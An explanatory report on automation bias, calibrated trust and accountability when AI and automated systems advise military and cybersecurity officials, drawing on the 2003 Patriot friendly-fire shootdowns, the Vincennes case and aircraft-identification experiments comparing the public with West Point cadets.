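# Trust, accountability and training when AI advises security officials and cybersecurity managers

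## Trust, accountability and capacity when AI advises security officials

Governments, armed forces and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise their security staff. These decision-support systems summarise reports, propose targets or rate the danger of an alert on a computer network, and leave the decision to a person. When someone must approve the output before it takes effect, there is a human in the loop. The value of this arrangement depends on whether that person can tell good advice from bad, and on whether anyone is accountable for the result when the advice is wrong.

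### The people who receive the advice

Ministers, military commanders and intelligence analysts who use AI all need provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what anyone has done to it since. A finished summary easily hides that record. For a minister, who is far from the raw material, a language model might condense several hundred diplomatic cables into a one-page estimate of whether a neighbour's troop movements are an exercise or preparation for an attack. A military commander works closer to the raw material. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes software that processes large streams of sensor data, and target-recognition systems under development for which the operator defines the kind of target and the area. A commander might receive a ranked list of forty vehicles that such software has picked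 out of drone video. An intelligence analyst might get two satellite images of a harbour, with the ships that moved between them already marked.

In civilian cyber defence, the chief information security officer (CISO) runs an organisation's cybersecurity. A CISO might use a ranking of two thousand software flaws by likelihood of attack to decide which servers to take offline for repair. Below the CISO, a manager runs the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's networks and investigates alerts. Much of the team's work is alert triage, which means deciding which alerts to close, investigate or escalate. An AI assistant might attribute a 3 a.m. login from an unfamiliar country to an employee on holiday and recommend closing the alert.

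Advice is much easier to check in some of these jobs than in others. The SOC analyst can phone the employee, but the minister will not reread the cables. This matters because studies reviewed in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) suggest that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance on AI better than whether they are given an explanation.

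### Trusting too much and too little

Some scholars object to saying that people trust machines, because trust between people assumes goodwill as well as competence. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) define trust more narrowly, as positive expectations of how the system will perform, with no assumption about its motives. Under this definition, trust is calibrated when people's reliance on the system matches how reliable it is at the task at hand.

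Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two errors that result from this bias. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice. In a civilian example that did not involve AI, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was faulty. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a security operations center (SOC) overlooks an intruder whose activity set off no alert.

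Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject automated advice that is more reliable than their own judgement. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it outperformed humans overall. A commander who has watched a system misidentify one truck may ignore the system's advice for the rest of the campaign and be worse off.

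Calibrated trust can even mean leaving control entirely to the computer. Kahn cites the US Navy F/A-18 flight manual, which instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for it.

### Four outcomes of a recommendation

Advice is either right or wrong, and the official either follows it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right. One official accepts them all. A suspicious colleague rejects half of the right ones but, assuming the best case for suspicion, also rejects every wrong one.

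| Outcome | Accepts everything | Rejects half of the right advice and all of the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 90 | 45 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong advice followed (over-reliance) | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Correct decisions in all | 90 | 55 |

The credulous official makes many more correct decisions than the sceptic, and her lead would be larger if the sceptic rejected every second recommendation blindly, which would leave the sceptic with 50 correct. But this count treats all mistakes as equal. The credulous official wrongly accepts ten recommendations, while the sceptic wrongly rejects 45. The sceptic therefore does better if a wrong acceptance is more than four and a half times as harmful as a wrong rejection, or nine times if she rejects blindly. Striking a civilian building is easily that much worse than missing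 a truck. Leaving an intruder inside a network is also that much worse than spending twenty minutes of an analyst's time on a needless investigation, but 45 such investigations take fifteen hours, which a SOC has to find.

An official who accepts every recommendation from a good system will get good results without using any judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this compliance and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. An official who followed 86 of the 90 right recommendations and rejected eight of the ten wrong ones would make 94 correct decisions, more than either of her colleagues. But Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

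The table also leaves out what the official thought before seeing the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cautions that counting accepted advice does not distinguish people who relied on the AI from people who already agreed with it. Researchers can separate the two by recording a first answer before they show the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out this scheme, in which over-reliance means abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice. Officials seldom record a first answer when making real decisions, so investigators may be unable to tell after a failed operation whether the software changed anyone's mind.

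Under-reliance on AI advice can be more common than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment with quiz teams, players failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct, but this rate rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

An error of omission fits the table only if the absence of an alarm counts as advice. When a monitoring system raises no alarm, that amounts to a recommendation not to act, and an operator who does nothing has followed it. Nothing on the screen prompts her to check whether the system missed something.

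### Why a more accurate system can invite more bias

Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes checking each recommendation. If the system is right 90% of the time, she finds an error every 50 minutes on average and has good reason to keep looking. If it is right 99% of the time, she finds one every 500 minutes on average, which is longer than an eight-hour shift. Her vigilance can then fall faster than the error rate, because many days of careful checking turn up nothing and skipping a check usually does no visible harm.

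Research and experience both fit this account. Beck and colleagues cite work in which automation bias strengthened after an algorithm had shown superior performance, and other work where people made more errors if they saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses. Kahn and colleagues recount that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software in 2016 and wrote that he grew so comfortable he missed his exits while reading emails. The first fatal US accident involving Autopilot happened weeks later. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts. After the Army's automated Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, an American general wrote that the operator's day was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic," as quoted by Breaking Defense.

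The more accurate system may still be better. If officials accept every recommendation, a system that is 99% accurate leads to one error per hundred, compared with ten at 90%. But the total number of errors will be the same if the organisation responds by processing ten times as many cases. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that military AI can vastly increase the number of potential targets while cutting the time for each decision to minutes or seconds. Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors occur. A system that is right 99% of the time in familiar conditions may fail badly against an enemy who has changed tactics, after its users have stopped checking its recommendations.

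Apparent signs of reliability can make people rely more on an AI even when those signs are unrelated to its accuracy. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the two kinds of evidence agreed. Participants who could see the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and specifications followed its advice more when these assessments agreed, but were no more cautious when they conflicted. Judging used-car prices is very different from intelligence work, but analysts also combine separate sources and are reassured when they agree.

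### The International AI Safety Report on automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest official summary of the evidence, drawing on over 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information. It notes that older automated systems have led users into errors of both omission and commission in aviation and monitoring tasks. For AI, it cites evidence from assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and a writing study in which a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions participants expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. Evidence of bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since the report's previous edition in January 2025. The size and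 persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

Their main example is the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. Those who viewed AI favourably also missed more errors than sceptics. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference.

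How far this applies to a command post is uncertain, because the participants were online workers with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four had tested domain experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the evidence for bias was much weaker wherever a study combined experts with realistic tasks. Professional experience therefore probably gives some protection, but prolonged use of AI may weaken that protection. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

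The remedies they list include giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance, making them think slowly before accepting its output, and running "reliance drills" to test whether an organisation's staff over-rely on AI. They also mention making people more accountable for their decisions, which presupposes some agreement on who is accountable for what.

### Who answers when the advice is wrong

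Suppose the SOC analyst closes the alert about the night-time login, and the "employee on holiday" turns out to be a thief who copies the customer database. Causal responsibility belongs to everyone whose act or omission contributed, which here means the analyst, the manager who set a target of two minutes per alert, the engineers who trained the assistant, and the executive who bought it. Legal responsibility falls on whoever a statute, contract or court makes liable, and that may be the company, even though no director saw the alert. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and here it might rest with the CISO, who answers to the board.

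Bovens gives the standard account of that duty in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody has to read it or reply. A defence ministry that releases the error rate of its targeting software is transparent, and it becomes accountable when a committee can summon the minister and ask why she considered that rate acceptable.

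In large organisations, so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors, including data suppliers, developers and procurement officers. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, because it would clear every colleague in turn and leave nobody responsible. He also rejects ignorance as an excuse, arguing that an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. For example, a CISO who knows that her triage assistant is wrong about one alert in a hundred cannot excuse such an error by saying she did not expect it.

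In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals, which left its proposals only loosely connected to its diagnosis. He would have investigators separate personal mistakes from structural defects, and then appoint named overseers who have the independence and knowledge to correct the structure and who would be answerable if it failed again.

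Blame can also fall too readily on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators, the readings the operators did have were misleading, and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks. Elish finds the same pattern in the treatment of the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard.

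A human in the loop can easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, and analysts disagree about how to avoid this. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from a US advocacy group, treats the brittleness and opacity of military AI as design problems that operators cannot fix, because the conditions for real oversight are largely set once a system is in the field. It calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Kahn thinks the main danger is how people use the systems and over-rely on them. She considers armed forces well placed to manage that danger because they control their users' training, doctrine and testing, and she expects them to assign responsibility for AI accidents much as they do when a ship runs aground. That comparison holds only if the officer had the information and time to steer, and Elish's cases cast doubt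 on whether operators do.

The disagreement bears on how much training can achieve. Capacity-building means giving an institution the skills, staff, procedures and tools to use and check AI advice, and a course for operators provides only part of that. Balis and O'Neill consider trust at the organisational level the hardest to establish and arguably the most critical. An inquiry into any case of AI advice therefore has to establish why officials trusted or rejected the advice, who answered for the result, and what training or institutional change followed.

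## Automated air defence in the US Army and Navy

Armed forces relied on automated advice for decades before software began to learn from data. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both use radar and computers to find incoming aircraft and missiles, identify the hostile ones and guide interceptors towards them. Both systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot units shot down two aircraft on their own side. The inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns explain the operators' mistakes in unusual detail, although some of the American reports remain classified.

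### How a Patriot battery decides what to fire at

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, several launch stations and a control station, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS. In 2003 the control station was a van where two people ran engagements.

The radar first detects an object and follows it as a "track". The computer then classifies the track, largely from the way the object flies. It might be an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The next step, identification, determines whose object it is. The evidence includes the track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A missing reply is evidence that the object is not friendly, but it can also mean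 that a friendly aircraft's transponder is broken.

A 1987 U.S. Army manual describes separate settings for identifying tracks and firing at them. In manual identification mode, an operator labels each track as friend, unknown or hostile, and in automatic mode the computer does it. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the computer ranks the threats but an operator must fire, which keeps a human in the loop. In automatic engagement mode, the computer fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort a missile in flight, and the launchers cannot fire while on standby.

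In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years recalls asking a contractor's engineer where the firing logic for its automatic mode came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, a system for defending against a nuclear missile attack, when commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

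That changed after the 1991 Gulf War. During the war, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step, and the Army came home confident in the system. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft and wrote a paper in 1992 warning against the automatic mode, but could not persuade the Army's system and training developers. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

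### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the loss of the second aircraft. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

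The inquiry put the time for the decision at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the sequence, but either would allow little time to investigate.

The crew had few ways to check the symbol. Their IFF equipment could send encrypted queries but lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but a query in that mode might also have failed. There is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during its mission, and its transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The crew also lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio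 through a neighbouring battery.

The crew could have waited, and the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, and they had been trained to fire early.

Much had gone wrong before the symbol appeared. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, but the inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria. The planners of the return route had also not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

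It is unclear how much the automatic mode contributed to the shootdowns. Hawley links both to the Army's reliance on it, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track. If that happened here, having a human in the loop did not prevent the shootdown.

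### The US Navy F/A-18

According to Hawley, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier after a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that, in his last email home, he had named avoiding American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns. According to Hawley's reconstruction, electromagnetic interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor reached the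 place where the ballistic missile should have been, searched for a target with its own seeker and found White's F/A-18.

The check failed because the person making it did not know what his order would do. He could have found out by asking the batteries what mode they were in. He could also have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board later held that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley suspects that the board was judging with hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

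NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary of the investigation did not say which procedures or explain the mistake, so Hawley's account, in which the computer tracked a missile that did not exist, rests mainly on his access to the people and documents involved.

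### Why the crews trusted the system

Patriot performed well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But the crews also had about 41,000 coalition flights overhead.

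With so few real missiles, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. If the computer misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of the alarms would be false. Patriot units actually shot down fewer, about one friendly flight in 20,000, but those two aircraft still made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. The other nine engagements were all against ballistic missiles, so the Tornado was the only target that an American crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the campaign.

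The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation, by crews trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. It also blamed the encrypted IFF system, which had performed very badly there and in many earlier exercises, and the weak links between air defence units, which it wrote could leave a battery "very much alone".

The British inquiry also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and covered too little about threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms. A crew could therefore complete its training without any practice in overruling the computer.

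Hawley investigated how the Army had come to train people this way. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, requested the study because he was worried about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the investigators' reports, interviewed staff and watched crews train during 2004. They found that earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in important posts after 1991, even though automation had made the job harder to learn, because operators now had to supervise a complicated machine and recognise the rare occasions when it was wrong.

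Hawley had predicted trouble, so he has an interest in showing that he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found fault with the training, and he quotes the Army's own classified inquiry as criticising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". He concludes that a badly trained crew makes any automated system fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. The operators' automation bias led to errors of commission, but they had been doing what the Army taught them.

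### Who was held responsible, and what changed

Nobody took personal blame for the downing of the Tornado. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report. The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, involving the Patriot's software, the crew's training, the aircraft and airspace planning. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, which the inquiry handled by making recommendations on many of the faults.

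An individual came closer to being blamed for the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley says the Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile. Hawley thought this unwarranted, since the crews had acted as their training and commanders encouraged them to. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Both accounts can be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation, but neither Hawley nor Ricks says they did. A reprimand would have made the tactical director what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, though he did give the order, and someone had to be responsible for knowing what it would do.

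The British changes dealt mostly with the aircraft and its route. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that the crew of every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The inquiry also called for closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who operated in it.

The US Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the Army never found out what harm the rule would have done. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot firing in 2017.

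The Army also changed its training. Instructors added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Perhaps the most important change, according to Hawley, was the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one.

Later tests suggest the improvement was limited. The Army developed new software to address the faults of 2003 and tried it with a unit that had trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The trainers completed the scheduled events, but the crews did not reach their performance targets. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the existing standard provided. The trial also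 included a new battalion-level command post, loosely modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis ship, so that two people in a van would no longer decide whether to fire.

### How the Navy uses Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the systems have similar automatic functions but the Army and Navy use them differently. An Aegis crew can switch on separate sets of rules, which the Navy calls doctrines. One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities to tracks, and a third clears false tracks, such as those caused by weather, from the display. Of the two that govern firing, one alerts the crew to a threat and leaves the engagement to them, and the other fires automatically unless someone intervenes. The crew can therefore automate the routine work and keep the decision to fire. Patriot has comparable settings, but Hawley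 describes its automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence the firing logic.

For both services, theatre commanders set the rules of engagement and the criteria for self-defence, but practice differs below that level. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Army's default in 2002 was to let Patriot fire automatically.

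The Navy also taught sailors to be more suspicious of the equipment. A 1991 training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warns that the IFF may be faulty and advises sending as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not answer. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. Sailors who followed that advice would have fired on the Tornado too. Distrust of a machine makes people more careful only if they have another source of information and time to use it.

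### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes case to show that bias against automation can also kill. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending, and the ship fired. On this reading, the case is the opposite of the Patriot cases because the crew rejected correct information from a machine.

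The evidence for this is thinner than for the Patriot cases. Kahn and colleagues cite the Defense Department's formal investigation of 1988 for the circumstances of the shootdown, but they rely on a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings* for the claim that Aegis was right and the crew overlooked it. They write that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", which is different from rejecting it. This may not have been algorithm aversion, since someone can misread an altitude display while trusting it completely.

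A note in the same paper points to other explanations. After the shootdown, a Navy research programme on decisions under stress examined the design of the Aegis displays and the crew's tendency to interpret new information as confirming what they already expected. Hawley also says that Patriot's developers ignored earlier warnings about the problems of supervising automated systems, including the Vincennes shootdown and the Three Mile Island accident. The Navy issued the sceptical training manual three years after the shootdown, so the manual is not evidence that the crew had learned to distrust Aegis.

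The distinction matters for training. If the sailors distrusted a reliable system, they would need experience of it being right. If they misread it, they would need better displays, and if they saw what they expected to see, they would need practice with contacts that look hostile but turn out to be harmless. Kahn and colleagues do not establish which explanation is correct, and they do not report who, if anyone, the Navy held responsible or how it changed its training afterwards.

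The Navy gave people a larger part in the decision, but its one disaster in this comparison killed about a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns together. The accidents are too few, and their circumstances too different, to show which service's approach is safer.

### Lessons for AI that learns from data

ARI cites Patriot and Aegis as evidence that weapons which select and engage targets under defined conditions are decades old. The arithmetic of rare threats applies to any system that sorts friend from foe, however it was built. The problem faced by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is just as general. They had to judge the computer's answer with little information from any other source. Telling such a crew to be more critical achieves little unless they also have a second source of information or permission to wait.

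The causes of an error are harder to find in a system that learns. The RAF inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, see that they were too broad and say how to narrow them. A model trained on thousands of radar tracks usually contains no explicit criteria, so investigators have to infer from tests what it responds to. Such a model might have distinguished the Tornado from a missile by combining more details of the aircraft's flight, but its developers would have needed data on similar cases to train and test it.

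Crew training also goes out of date differently when a system uses a learned model instead of written rules. Once instructors know that Patriot can mistake a descending aircraft with a dead transponder for a missile, they can teach crews to look for this error, and the lesson holds until someone changes the software. Retraining a learned model may fix one error and introduce another that nobody has seen. Its owners would have to test it again after each update and tell the crews what they found. The Army failed to do this before 2003, even with rules its engineers could read.

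## The aircraft identification experiments with the public, cadets and officers

Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns had to reconstruct what the crews thought before the computer classified the aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recorded people's first judgements as they made them, in a task much like the Patriot crews' own, deciding whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Kahn later helped repeat the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians of similar age and education, but it is not clear that their training was the reason.

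### How the experiment worked

In 2022, polling firms gave the survey to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples represented the whole adult population except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents. The final version of Horowitz and Kahn's paper appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

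Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In five practice rounds, they had as long as they liked and found out immediately whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to look, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In the last five test rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

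After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation from a supposed team member and then gave a final answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still going through them, and whether its recommendation was right or wrong. In addition to these eight combinations, there was a ninth condition in which participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

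The adviser was a line of text, not an actual AI. Half of the eight combinations contained wrong advice, so even the "extensively" tested adviser was right only about half the time. Participants did not know this, and after the practice rounds they got no feedback that could have revealed it. The experiment therefore shows how people react to the description of an adviser, but not how trust develops over months of use, as it did among the Patriot crews.

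### The curve between AI background and reliance

Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn expected this to depend on a score they call AI background. It combines knowledge, measured by two quiz questions; familiarity, based on how much a person had heard or read about AI; and experience, based on programming and on using applications such as translation software and recognising them as AI. Knowledge counted for only a fifth of the score because the quiz was so hard that 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions correctly.

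Their theory was that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little become overconfident in it, and those who know a lot have learned where it fails. The overconfidence is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. The results fit the theory. With other characteristics held at their averages, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The rise was steepest for familiarity alone, where the chance went from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%.

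The 16% at the right-hand end of the curve seems to apply to a perfect score, which nobody achieved. For the highest actual score, about 0.9 out of 1, the same equation gives roughly 19%. The most knowledgeable participants thus relied on the AI less than those with moderate knowledge, but about as much as those who knew nothing.

Changing an answer is also not necessarily a sign of automation bias, because the advice may have been right. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from participants who had done badly during practice. When those with little AI background changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, they corrected a mistake only about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most AI background. But the researchers could not assign AI background at random, and people who know more about AI may also take surveys more carefully.

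Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they changed their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong later switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The description of the adviser's testing had a smaller effect, under two percentage points on average, and made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general.

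### The West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to West Point cadets in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the test. For comparison, they selected the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

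| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, predicted share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
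| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was human | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The figures for following and rejecting advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check what the adviser told them. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the advice was right, when nobody could have made this error. The regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, leaves those rounds out. Since about half of all the advice was wrong, this roughly doubles the percentages, to 8.3% and 18.2%. The higher percentages are more useful because they measure how often wrong advice misleads people when they get it. The cadets'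 figure is uncertain because they made only 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

Even the second pair of figures may understate the gap between cadets and the public. When there are only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts a participant only if their first answer was right. The cadets were better at the task, so wrong advice contradicted them more often. If both groups did as well in the easier test rounds as in practice, cadets gave up about 10% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public gave up about 35%.

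The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to believe. Only about half of the rounds contained correct advice, so if the cadets rejected it in 44.4% of all rounds, that would mean they rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues conclude from these figures that cadets and civilians were equally prone to algorithm aversion, and that both groups were far more prone to it than to automation bias.

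The likely explanation is that "following" advice meant changing one's answer to match it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, read that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as rejecting the advice. The researchers say they restricted the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what counting every easier round with AI advice would give. If the cadets were right 77% of the time unaided, only about 60 rounds gave them a correct recommendation that contradicted their first answer, but the researchers counted 229 rejections. That count is therefore very weak evidence about whether cadets are too suspicious of AI, or more suspicious than anyone else. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

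Cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. They changed their answer almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while it made no significant difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The comparison group barely reacted to either. (Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about double those in the table, without explaining the difference. The gap between the groups is similar.)

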